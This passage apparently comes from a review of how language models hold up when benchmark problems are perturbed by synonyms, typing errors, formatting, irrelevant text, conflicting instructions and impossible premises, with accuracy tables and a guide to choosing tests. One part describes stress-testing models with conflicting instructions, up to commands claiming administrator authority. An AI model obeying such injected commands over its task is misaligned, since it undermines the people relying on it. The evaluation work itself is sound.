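The order of the models on MMLU hardly changed with synonyms, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Someone choosing a model by its MMLU score would usually have made the same choice with either wording. The rankings on SQuAD and a set of open-ended clinical questions were less stable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

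### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered one character in each of 10% of the words. They either replaced it with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapped it with the next character. The averages below cover GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense:

| Model | Unchanged | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
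| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to keyboard errors in Zhu and colleagues' study, but far more consistent in Jiang and Zhai's test of reworded premises. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries the initial misreading further. Their finding needs repeating, because each GPT model answered only 100 questions from each test. Keyboard errors lowered the model's score by 5.4 points more with reasoning than without it. If about a fifth of the answers changed in each mode, the standard error of that difference would be around 3 points, so the evidence is borderline.

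A more serious problem with the arithmetic questions is that swapping characters can change the numbers. A misspelt word is usually recognisable, but if 12 becomes 21, nobody can tell from the altered question that the number has changed. A model that solves the new problem correctly is then marked wrong. In a sample of GSM8K answers from four open models, 77% of the correct answers became wrong when the swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it did not. Leaving the numbers unchanged would have prevented this. Altered numbers can't explain all the drops in scores, though, since GPT-5.4 with high effort also fell from 86% to 63% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage.

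Errors caused by misspelling reflect how a model reads more than how it reasons. Adding "um" or "you know" barely affected the open models, so extra length does not explain the errors. According to Zhu and colleagues, misspelling breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, which distort both what the model reads and which parts of the text it attends to. In another experiment, scores fell by 21.0 points when they misspelt the relevant part of a problem, and by 2.5 points when they misspelt an irrelevant sentence of equal length.

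### Seven kinds of stress on the same problems

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic and altered them in seven ways, each at five levels. Automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 candidates. The table gives accuracy on the altered problems, with more weight on those whose text changed most:

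| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors and similar noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Padding with inessential detail | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
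| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Question made unanswerable | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

Typing errors barely affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash in Golsefid's tests, which checked that every number stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues' method did not require this. The models and the amount of noise differ too, but the contrast supports the suspicion that corrupted numbers caused many of the failures on GSM8K. The same two models also coped with sentences that an automatic judge had confirmed were irrelevant.

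All four models did worse when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a command that claimed to come from an administrator. Golsefid defines collapse as accuracy below 80% of the model's own baseline. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the second level and Phi-4-mini at the fourth, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not collapse until the fifth. It is debatable whether this is a failure of reasoning, because someone who adds "ignore the discount" to a problem may want the model to ignore it. The test needs a clear rule about which instruction takes priority, and then it measures whether the model follows that rule.

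When an unanswerable question lacked essential information, the models pointed this out at least 92% of the time. When the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, objected 47% of the time. The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, but it did not stop the models from pointing out missing information. GPT-4o mini judged all the responses to these questions, including its own, so people should check a sample of its judgments.

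In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, too, making a problem impossible caused more failures than any other change. Two different tests therefore suggest that models often fail to detect contradictions.

### What connective edits add and what they miss

Most of the changes in this section do not affect the correct answer, so they cannot detect a model that ignores "and", "or" and "not". Changing the numbers in a problem does change the answer, but the method stays the same, so a model could memorise the sequence of operations and insert the new numbers. Changing a connective can make the argument invalid, and a solver can confirm that the conclusion no longer follows.

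Connective edits have their own disadvantages. With three possible labels, a guess is right a third of the time, whereas a guess at a numerical answer, such as Oliver's 190 kiwis, is unlikely to be right. The questions must also translate reliably into formulas, which rules out most ordinary writing. No solver can calculate the right response to an open-ended medical question, and people rarely write requests as lists of premises. Makers of logic tests usually discard contradictory premises, which removes the kind of question on which Golsefid's models did worst. A fourth label, Contradictory, would let them use the solver to test for this weakness too.

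### Which weaknesses have shrunk

Robustness to formatting is one of the clearest improvements. Golsefid cites a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that changing only the format could shift accuracy on a single task by as much as 76 points. Such changes made no noticeable difference on arithmetic problems for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Clearly irrelevant information has also become a minor problem, at least for these two models and Claude Opus 4.6. Changing names and numbers was already harmless for GPT-4o in 2024.

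Typing errors still affected GPT-5.4 in August 2026, although the size of the effect on arithmetic is uncertain. The evidence for the other weaknesses is older. Golsefid tested conflicting instructions and impossible premises on models from 2024 and 2025, and Kostić and colleagues tested synonyms on models from the same years. Ariyani and colleagues tested shuffled premises only on small models with special training. None of the studies in this section tested a model newer than GPT-5.4, so they cannot show whether these weaknesses persist in the leading models of late 2026.

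### Choosing a test

| What an evaluator wants to know | Suitable change | Basis for the correct answer | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model follow "and", "or" and "not"? | Change connectives, with balanced labels | A solver, once people have checked the sentences against the formulas | A wrong formula, an ambiguous "or", a harder argument |
| Has it memorised answers? | Put new numbers of similar size into a template | A program that calculates the answer | Arithmetic slips |
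| Can it ignore what does not matter? | Add an irrelevant clause | The original answer, if people agree that the clause is irrelevant | A clause that a sensible reader would use |
| Does it depend on the order of the premises? | Shuffle or repeat them | The definition of entailment | Run-to-run variation |
| Does it depend on familiar vocabulary? | Replace words with synonyms | The original answer, if people confirm that the meaning is the same | Mangled technical terms |
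| Can it cope with careless typing? | Misspell words but protect the numbers | The original answer | Words that nobody could reconstruct |
| Does it notice an impossible question? | Add a contradiction | A solver for logic questions, human judgement elsewhere | A prompt that insists on an answer |
| Does it keep to its task? | Add a conflicting instruction | A stated rule about which instruction takes priority | A reasonable belief that the user has changed the task |
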